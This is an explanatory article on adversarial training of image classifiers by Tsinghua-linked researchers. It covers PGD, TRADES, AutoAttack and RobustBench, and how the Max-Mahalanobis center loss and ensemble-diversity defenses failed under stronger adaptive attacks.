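# Adversarial Training Refinements and Diffusion-Generated Training Data from Tsinghua-Linked Researchers

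## Adversarial training, its attacks and the researchers behind these studies

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. It is used mostly on image classifiers, which take a picture as a grid of numbers and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes. A classifier can label ordinary photographs with high accuracy and still mislabel copies with changes too small for a person to notice. These copies are called adversarial examples. At every training step, the developer makes new adversarial examples against the network and trains it to classify them correctly.

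From 2018 to 2023, a group around Jun Zhu and Hang Su at Tsinghua University in Beijing worked on adversarial training. In the later years, former members at Sea AI Lab in Singapore did part of this work. The researchers proposed new loss functions, compared training settings that most papers had left unexamined, looked for the causes of overfitting, and later trained on images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. Measured robustness rose considerably over those years. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from better methods and how much from settings, data and computing power, and the answer depends on what the robustness scores measure.

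### The attacker's limit

The definition of an adversarial example must limit how much an attacker can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace it with a different picture. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts with an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y. The threat model is the set of all valid images within a distance ε of x, and an adversarial example is any image in that set that the classifier assigns to a class other than y.

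Most work in this field uses one of two distances. A digital image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single value. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps. For example, the attacker can change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108.

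The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual limit here is 128/255, or about 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to shift one color value by 128 steps, about half the full range, or could spread it evenly over 256 values and shift each by 8. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that limits are this small so that the true label of the picture should stay the same, which means the classifier's answer should not change either.

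### PGD and the basic form of adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of n images, in the notation of Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

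Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ(x) for the class probabilities it assigns to image x, and S(x_i) for the set of images that the attacker may substitute for x_i. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is large when the network is confidently wrong. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted image with the highest loss. Training is the outer minimum, which adjusts the weights to make that highest loss low, so that every other image in the set has a low loss too.

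The catch is the inner maximum. For a large network nobody can compute it exactly, and developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD begins at a random point inside S(x) and repeats one update:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x' + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives, for every color value in the image, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, suppose a red value starts at its original 100 and its gradient stays positive. Four steps raise it to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. PGD-10, which Dong and colleagues use for both training and testing, takes ten such steps.

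The PGD-AT training method follows from this. At each step, the developer runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights using only the altered images.

PGD only approximates the maximum, so its users need some reason to think it comes close. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They added that the experiment could not rule out isolated points of much higher loss, and later attacks did find weaknesses that PGD had missed. They also observed that robust networks need far more capacity than ordinary ones, which is one reason later record models are so large. Their best network for CIFAR-10, the main benchmark in this field, classified 46% of test images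 correctly under PGD.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the main alternative to PGD-AT. Their method, TRADES, keeps the unaltered image in the loss and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \cdot \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}.$$

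The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction on the attacked image is from the prediction on the clean one. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. PGD solves the inner problem here too, but it starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise added. At the clean image, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, which gives PGD no direction to move in.

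The argument for this loss divides errors under attack into two kinds. The classifier gets some images wrong without any attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. The robust error is the sum of the two shares, and Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which lowering one raises the other. Inputs are points on a line, and the correct label flips after every interval of length ε. A classifier that has learned the pattern perfectly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify every input, because a permitted change can always move the point into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that returns the same label for everything is wrong half the time, and attacks do not increase its error.

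On real images the effect is milder but still clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 at several values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. At β = 0.1 it classified 91.31% of clean images and 26.53% of attacked ones correctly. At β = 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Because raising β increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, it is risky to compare two methods on either number alone. Later papers mostly set β to 5 or 6 on this dataset.

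The penalty term does not contain the label y, so developers can compute it on unlabeled images, which opened a way to train on more data. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

### The benchmark and its attacks

Nearly all the Tsinghua group's main results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and a separate set for testing. The group usually trained either a ResNet-18 or a Wide ResNet (WRN). A WRN's name gives its depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. WRN-70-16 is much larger. The researchers reported clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy,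 the share that it still classifies correctly under attack.

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is reported with it. Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every permitted change to every image, which is computationally infeasible even for very simple networks. An attack can show that an image is vulnerable but not that it is robust, since a stronger attack might succeed, so every published figure is an upper bound. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released, a WRN-34-10, had 56.61% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered this by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%, but Croce and Hein got 53.08% with a more varied set of attacks.

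Some defenses are far less robust than they appear, usually because of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer help an attacker find nearby inputs that the network misclassifies. Croce and Hein show how easily this can happen in a network that computes class scores, called logits, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to use. A 2019 defense by Atzmon and colleagues appeared to keep 79.67% robust accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, compared with 81.30% accuracy on clean images. When Croce and Hein used a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, they measured a robust accuracy of only 41.16%.

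AutoAttack is their remedy, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It works like PGD but chooses its own step size, starting large and halving it when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. The second is Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio,

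$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b - a}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where a is the logit of the correct class, b is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Scaling all the logits changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick with the factor of 1,000 no longer works. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in 48 cases, by more than ten points in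 13 of them.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and others cover the ℓ2 limit and larger datasets. Croce and colleagues set it up because, even with more than 3,000 papers published on adversarial examples, it was often unclear which defenses improved robustness and which only defeated the usual attacks. They therefore exclude models that standard attacks handle badly, which are those that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization procedure for every input. A new entry needs a public paper and, as a rule, the trained weights, so that the maintainers can repeat the test. The table also marks models that used extra training data, but an early entry trained with a million synthetic images was not marked.

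Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, and the stricter test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defense. Croce and colleagues describe a defense whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack. They noticed that Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, had been more effective than the attacks with full access to the network, a common symptom of gradient masking. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The leaderboard now flags any model that shows this symptom and lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

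Robust overfitting occurs when further training lowers robust accuracy on test images while still raising it on the training images. The standard countermeasure is to stop training early. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) treat early stopping as a default and report each network's results from the point in training where its PGD-10 accuracy was highest.

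### The researchers

Tianyu Pang, Yinpeng Dong, Xiao Yang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu recur as authors in these studies. All five are listed on *Bag of Tricks* under Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Dong and Zhu list a company, RealAI, as a second affiliation on the memorization paper by Dong and colleagues. Its second author, Ke Xu, belonged to Carnegie Mellon University and was visiting Tsinghua at the time.

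Pang is the first author of most of the studies. Sun (2026), in *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*, reports that Pang started a doctorate under Zhu in 2017 and belonged to teams that won contests in attacking and defending classifiers in 2017 and 2018. Even with this experience of attacks, the group's own defenses did not always withstand them. Pang finished the doctorate in 2022 and became a senior research scientist at Sea AI Lab, then left for the Chinese internet company Tencent in early 2026. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan* reports that Pang started on February 4 as chief research scientist of the company's large model team. Su, Dong and Zhu still publish together. ML Anthology's publication list *Su, Hang* includes a 2026 conference paper by all three on the safety of reasoning models.

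Pang's move explains why the later papers have weaker ties to Tsinghua. The 2022 paper on the definition of robust error was joint work, with Yang and Zhu at Tsinghua and Min Lin and Shuicheng Yan at Sea AI Lab. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists only Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab as affiliations. Zekai Wang, who shares first authorship with Pang, did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. The paper's connection to Tsinghua is through Pang and Chao Du, who together with Zhu had written the earliest of the group's papers below.

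### The studies in order

The years are those of the conferences; preprints of some papers came out a year earlier.

- 2018: *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, on where a network should place the features of each class.
- 2019: *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, on training several networks to differ in their mistakes.
- 2020: *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced the Max-Mahalanobis center loss.
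- 2020: *Mixup Inference*, on blending an input with other images before classifying it.
- 2020: *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, on fixing the length of features and weights.
- 2021: *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, on training settings.
- 2022: *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, on random labels and robust overfitting.
- 2022: *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, on the trade-off behind TRADES.
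- 2023: *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, on generated training images.

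## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss and how it failed

The Tsinghua group's earliest defense was meant to avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. It left the training images unaltered and changed the last stage of the network, on the theory that a classifier is harder to fool if its internal representations of different classes are far apart.

### Class centers as far apart as possible

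In an image classifier, many layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called the feature, and a last linear layer turns the feature into logits. Ordinary training adjusts all these layers together. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) kept the layers that produce the feature and replaced the last layer with a rule that has no learned parameters. Each class gets a fixed point in feature space, its center, and the network assigns an image to the class whose center is nearest to the image's feature.

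The reasoning starts from an idealized case. Suppose the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud around the center, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For classes of equal size, the classical method of linear discriminant analysis then picks the nearest center, and the boundary between two classes runs halfway between their centers. If Δ is the distance between the centers, the expected distance from a feature to that boundary is

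$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/8} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\Big[1 - 2\,\Phi\big(-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\Big],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once Δ exceeds 10, this is practically equal to Δ/2. An attacker can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so Pang and colleagues defined the classifier's robustness as the smallest of these distances over all pairs of classes. The best layout makes the smallest distance between any two centers as large as possible. Statisticians call a distance in units of a cloud's spread a Mahalanobis distance, hence the name Max-Mahalanobis distribution for clouds in this layout.

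Centers could move apart forever without some limit on their length. Let there be L centers μ₁, …, μ_L that sum to zero, none longer than r. Adding up the squared distances over all ordered pairs gives

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 = 2L \sum_i \|\mu_i\|^2 \le 2L^2 r^2.$$

There are L(L−1) such pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2Lr²/(L−1), and the smallest cannot exceed the average. A layout reaches the limit only if every center has length r and all pairs are equally far apart, which means

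$$\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j) = -\frac{1}{L-1}, \qquad \|\mu_i - \mu_j\| = r\sqrt{\frac{2L}{L-1}}.$$

Two centers sit at the ends of a line segment, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With L classes, the feature needs at least L−1 dimensions. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine between any two centers is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and they are about 1.49r apart. A short algorithm builds the centers one at a time, choosing each coordinate so that the new center has the right angle to the earlier ones. For three classes and r = 1, it returns (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

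The gain over randomly placed centers is modest, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which already puts the centers about 1.41r apart.

To train the network, Pang and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss with half the squared distance to each center, with a minus sign, as that class's logit. Because all centers have the same length, most terms cancel, and for a feature z of class y the loss becomes

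$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot \mu_y)}{\sum_{l} \exp(z \cdot \mu_l)}.$$

This is an ordinary softmax classifier whose last layer never changes. The only setting left to choose is r. If r is too small, the clouds overlap, and if it is too large, the network tends to overfit. Cross-validation led to r = 10.

This theory does not establish robustness, because its guarantee concerns distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. Wide spacing offers no protection if a small change to the image can move its feature across the gap between classes, and the derivation does not limit how far the feature can move. Pang and colleagues expected robustness in feature space to carry over to the input, but they did not prove this.

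Their experiments appeared to support their claims. They attacked a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, and let it change each color value by up to 0.04 of the full range, or about 10/255. The ordinary network kept 5.5% accuracy and the new one 91.2%, close to its 92.0% on clean images. With a limit five times as large, at which the changes are usually visible, the new network still scored 89.7%. In hindsight that was a warning sign, because even a truly robust network should lose accuracy as the attacker is allowed larger changes. A slower attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, fooled both networks on nearly every image, though it needed about four times as much distortion on the new one.

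### Replacing softmax with a squared distance

The second paper, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), addressed a possible shortage of training data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had shown in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take many more samples than learning an ordinary one, and had suggested that datasets like CIFAR-10 may be too small. Other groups responded by adding unlabeled images, while Pang and colleagues proposed to make better use of the existing labeled images. They reasoned that if training packed the features of a class densely enough, every feature would have plenty of neighbors from its own class, and the data would be locally sufficient.

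Softmax cross-entropy does little to bring this about. With h for the logits, the loss on an image of class y is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{l \neq y} \exp(h_l - h_y)\Big),$$

so only the differences between logits count. Usually one wrong class dominates the sum, and the loss then depends on a single difference. In an ordinary network, all features with the same difference lie on a flat surface. Training pushes a feature from one such surface to the next but exerts almost no pull along them, so features of the same class can end up far from each other. The loss also never quite reaches zero, and a feature can always lower it by moving further out. In practice the network's normalization layers keep features from drifting off indefinitely. Pang, in the lecture slides *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, calls this behavior the "curse" of softmax, and the 2018 loss suffers from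 it too, since it is a softmax loss with frozen weights.

The replacement is the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which keeps the fixed centers and drops the softmax:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - \mu_y\|^2.$$

The MMC loss is lowest when a feature is exactly at its class center, so training pulls every feature of a class toward one point. The center loss, an older method from face recognition, also pulls features toward class centers, but it learns the centers during training. If it is used alone, the features and centers can all shrink to zero, so developers have to combine it with softmax cross-entropy. The MMC loss avoids this problem because its centers are fixed. It also doesn't constrain the length of the features, unlike the losses with normalized features and a margin that the group adopted later in 2020.

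Pang and colleagues made the argument about crowding precise by defining sample density. Take the thin shell of feature space in which the loss lies between C and a slightly larger value, count the training features in it and divide by its volume. For the MMC loss this shell is a sphere of radius √(2C) around the center, and in d dimensions they obtained

$$\mathrm{density}(z) \;\propto\; \frac{N_y \; p_y(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}},$$

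where N_y is the number of training images in class y and p_y describes how their losses are distributed. As training drives C toward zero, the denominator shrinks extremely fast and the density climbs. (The paper treats the step in the loss as the thickness of the shell. An exact calculation gives the exponent (d−2)/2, which does not affect the argument.) For softmax losses the corresponding count includes only those images of class y that share the same strongest wrong class. On CIFAR-10 that is about 500 images on average, compared with 5,000 for the whole class.

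The formula shows that the new loss crowds the training features together, but it is less clear that this helps with the shortage of samples Schmidt and colleagues had described. Their result is about independent samples, and changing the loss doesn't add any. The density also describes only where the network places its training images, and the loss by itself doesn't constrain where the network places the different images an attacker makes.

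### The reported gains

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Pang and colleagues reported for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of untargeted PGD. AT stands for adversarial training, which used ten steps of either targeted or untargeted PGD. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong label.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50, ε = 8/255 | PGD-50, ε = 16/255 |
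|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 2018 loss | 92.4 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| MMC, random centers | 92.3 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Softmax, targeted AT | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| MMC, targeted AT | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Softmax, untargeted AT | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| MMC, untargeted AT | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

The second row amounts to a retraction of the 2018 result. A loss that had seemed to keep 91% accuracy under attack kept less than 10% at a slightly smaller limit, and no more than 1% under targeted PGD. The next two rows show that most of the new loss's apparent gain came from the squared distance. Centers in random directions gave 18.4% accuracy, and the optimal layout added only 6.4 points.

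Without AT, the new loss seemed to provide partial robustness while keeping clean accuracy close to the ordinary network's and adding little computing time. With untargeted AT, its advantage at the usual limit was 1.1 points. One of the larger gains looks odd, because when the limit doubled under targeted AT, the softmax network's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, while the MMC network's fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%.

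Pang and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the image. The MMC network kept 57% accuracy with 128 copies per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. The accuracy was approaching the figures for PGD with full access to the network, and they concluded that the robustness was real.

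### Thirteen defenses under adaptive attack

By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included tests against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these defenses were now robust. They chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. Where two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Three came from the Tsinghua group: the MMC loss, an ensemble method and a method that blends inputs.

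For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code, wrote down why the original attack might have missed something, and designed a new attack under the paper's own threat model. They kept the attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss and added complications only when that failed. All thirteen defenses were substantially less robust than reported, and most did no better than a baseline model. Since the attacks used only known techniques, they concluded that the problem was how researchers had been testing defenses. They published the results for every defense they selected, including those that failed for similar reasons. They picked the defenses for variety, so their results don't estimate the failure rate in the whole field. A NeurIPS referee for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also pointed out that the study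 mainly covers defenses without adversarial training.

They selected the MMC loss as an example of defenses that change the training loss, and expected it to be strong because it improved on an earlier defense. The network's largest logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant, a trick that had broken an older defense, lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. That worried them, because rescaling should make no difference to a sound attack. They then ignored the softmax and based their attack on the network's decision rule. For each class in turn, they used gradient descent to move the image's feature toward that class's center, minimizing ‖z − μ_i‖². Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, almost the same as the usual 8/255.

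Tramèr and colleagues contacted each defense's authors beforehand. For twelve defenses, the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked, and for one they did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues do not identify that defense, but three of the defenses were the Tsinghua group's, so the group must have accepted the result for at least two. Neither Pang's slides nor *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, the code page for the two papers, mentions the re-evaluation.

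### Why the first tests were too weak

The two papers describe the original evaluation differently. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it had no analysis of adaptive attacks and relied on PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Pang and colleagues devote a section to adaptive attacks and present their results for the MMC loss as adaptive ones. The released code may explain part of the confusion, because its attacks come from a general library that uses cross-entropy, and users who want an adaptive attack have to edit the library by hand, according to *Max-Mahalanobis Training*. The attacks had serious weaknesses whichever account is right.

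Cross-entropy is a very poor objective for attacking this network. With r = 10, the squared distance between two centers is about 222. If the logits are negative squared distances, a feature at its class's center has a logit of 0 for the correct class and about −222 for every other class, close to what Tramèr and colleagues saw. A gap that large makes the gradient round to zero, the same masking effect as multiplying all the logits by 1,000. Croce and Hein measured the effect on a larger MMC network, a ResNet-110 trained without AT. Its accuracy was about 86% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but less than 2% under the same PGD on a margin loss, which subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest wrong one.

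The adaptive objective had a subtler fault. For untargeted PGD, Pang and colleagues maximized the MMC loss itself, pushing the feature as far as possible from the right center. With r = 10 again, a feature halfway to another center is 7.45 away from its own, which gives a loss of 27.8, and one more small step produces an error. A feature that moves straight outward to twice the length of its center has a loss of 50, but the network still classifies it correctly because it is much closer to the right center than to any other. An attack that maximizes this loss can therefore end up at a correctly classified image with a high loss and miss a misclassified one with a lower loss. The MMC loss thus fails to meet Tramèr and colleagues' recommendation that a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack.

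In an appendix, Pang and colleagues describe a better attack objective, the difference between the distances to the right center and to the nearest wrong one, and call it the optimal choice for causing an error. They used it only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the results were much less favorable to MMC. An average ℓ2 change of 0.07 fooled the ordinary network and 0.17 fooled the MMC network, while the softmax network with untargeted AT required 0.68.

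Their targeted PGD used the right kind of objective, since it moved the feature toward a wrong center, as the later attack did. But a targeted attack of this kind tries only one wrong class per image. Tramèr and colleagues tried every class and counted an image as robust only if all the attempts failed. They also list the choice of optimization method among the lessons of this defense, including the type of attack and the number of steps and restarts.

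The SPSA test could not reveal the faulty objective because it used the same one. Agreement between two attacks with the same objective is some evidence that the gradients are usable, but not that the objective leads to errors. Attacks without gradients can also be too weak to show whether a defense works. Square Attack alone left the ResNet-110 with 35.82% accuracy, but Croce and Hein found that the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 0.00%, compared with a reported 31.4%.

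Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defenses in their study. One of the NeurIPS referees asked how many of the thirteen needed an attack made by hand. The MMC loss did not need one, because AutoAttack broke it completely without any adjustment. Another referee accepted after the rebuttal that handmade attacks do better than AutoAttack in many of the other cases.

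### What remains with adversarial training

The re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues gives figures only for the loss on its own, so it doesn't show whether the loss helps when added to adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested the combination on a ResNet-32 with 80.89% accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 55.0% to 43.48%. The network is still somewhat robust, as expected after adversarial training.

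The MMC loss probably did not contribute to this. The masking was still present, as PGD left about 56% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss but about 44% with the margin loss. For the adversarially trained softmax network of Mądry and colleagues, switching between the two losses changed accuracy by only about one point.

A direct comparison would need the same ResNet-32 trained with softmax and AT and evaluated under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein did not test. The network of Mądry and colleagues, a much larger WRN-34-10, scored 44.04%, with 87.14% on clean images. A ResNet-18 that another group trained with a fast form of AT scored 43.21%. The MMC loss may therefore have helped a small network perform comparably to bigger ones.

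The MMC loss probably made adversarial training slightly worse. In the original tests, the MMC network scored 55.0% and its softmax counterpart 53.9%. AutoAttack then lowered the MMC network's score by 11.5 points. The softmax network would have had to lose more than 10.4 points for the MMC network to stay ahead. In the same evaluation, the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, the ResNet-18 lost 2.9 and the TRADES network lost 3.4.

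## Ensemble diversity and mixup inference under stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other defenses from the Tsinghua group. One trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, and the other blends each incoming image with other images before classifying it. The group combined both with adversarial training, though neither requires it. In the re-evaluation, almost all the robustness each defense had seemed to add disappeared.

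### Networks that disagree about the wrong classes

An ensemble classifies an image by averaging the class probabilities of several networks, its members. An attacker has to mislead the average, which would be hard if each member needed a different change to the image. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change made to fool one network also fools others. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) attribute this partly to the usual practice of training each member separately on the same data, which can leave the members with similar predictions and weaknesses. They instead trained the members together, with an extra term in the loss that rewards them for differing.

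Under older definitions, an ensemble was more diverse when its members made errors on different images. This suits weak classifiers, but a modern network makes few errors on its training images, and training it to make more would lower its accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore excluded the correct class from their definition and trained the members to differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

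Take an image with label y, and let F^k be the class probabilities from member k. Delete the entry for y and rescale the rest so that the vector has length 1. With K members, these vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the ensemble diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\big(M^{\top} M\big).$$

This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the K vectors span. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every pair of vectors is perpendicular, and it is 0 when two members divide the wrong-class probability identically. For two members whose vectors are at an angle φ,

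$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\varphi \\ \cos\varphi & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - \cos^2\varphi = \sin^2\varphi.$$

For example, suppose both members assign 80% to dog when shown a picture of a dog. The first assigns 16% to cat and 4% to horse, and the second assigns 4% to cat and 16% to horse. The cosine is then 0.47, the angle about 62 degrees and the diversity 0.78. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the diversity reaches 1 only if no wrong class gets probability from both members.

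The full training loss subtracts two rewards from the members' ordinary losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F^k, y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}.$$

Here F̄ is the averaged prediction and H is its entropy, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly over the classes. The entropy term is necessary because diversity depends only on how each member divides probability among the wrong classes, not on the total. Without the entropy term, the cross-entropy loss would drive that total toward zero, and the best solution would be the same as with no regularizer. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, much as label smoothing does, and the diversity term determines how each member distributes it.

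Pang and colleagues derived the ideal solution for cases where the ensemble members can divide the wrong classes evenly. With three members, ten classes and their setting of α = 2, each member assigns about 59% probability to the correct class. The nine wrong classes are split into three groups of three, one for each member, and each member assigns about 14% to each class in its own group and nothing to the other six. The groups can differ from image to image, even within the same class.

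This should make transfer harder. Suppose a change to the dog picture pushes the first member toward cat. If the second member gives cat no probability and favors horse among the wrong classes, the same change is less likely to make it predict cat, and dog may still have the highest average probability.

The argument does not account for the fact that the regularizer only acts on predictions for unaltered training images and does not limit how fast those predictions change when the image does. It also leaves out that an attacker with full access to the ensemble does not need transfer, because PGD can follow the gradient of the averaged prediction.

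### Ten steps were too few

Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD attacks. They limited perturbations to 0.01 or 0.02, about one third and two thirds of the usual 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10, ε = 0.01 | PGD-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 93.2 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Entropy term only (α = 2, β = 0) | 93.3 | 43.2 | 26.8 |
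| Full regularizer (α = 2, β = 0.5) | 93.4 | 48.4 | 30.4 |

The entropy term alone accounted for about 20 of the 25 points gained at the smaller limit. It made the members more diverse even without explicitly rewarding diversity, because their probabilities could be spread in different ways. On clean images, the individual networks' error rates rose from 8.3%–8.7% to 9.3%–9.9%, but the ensemble's accuracy improved slightly. The regularizer added only about 10% to the training time. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%.

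Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason for this loss to hide gradients from an attacker, so they expected standard attacks to work. They noticed two oddities in the reported results. The basic iterative method tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in their starting point. At ε = 0.02, the diverse ensemble also appeared more robust than a model with adversarial training, which seemed unlikely. However, they compared 30.4% with 27.8%, figures from different attacks. Under the basic iterative method the diverse ensemble led by 31.0% to 27.8%, but under PGD it trailed by 30.4% to 32.8%.

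The step size probably explains the second oddity. The original attacks took ten steps of ε/10, so they could move a color value by at most ε. The basic iterative method starts from the clean image, where ε is just enough to reach the edge of the permitted range. PGD starts at a random point in that range, which is 2ε wide, so about half of the values start too far from the edge they are being moved toward to reach it.

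The re-evaluation used the group's released ensemble at ε = 0.01, where the reported accuracy was 48.4%. Tripling the attack's step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250 steps, and more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%.

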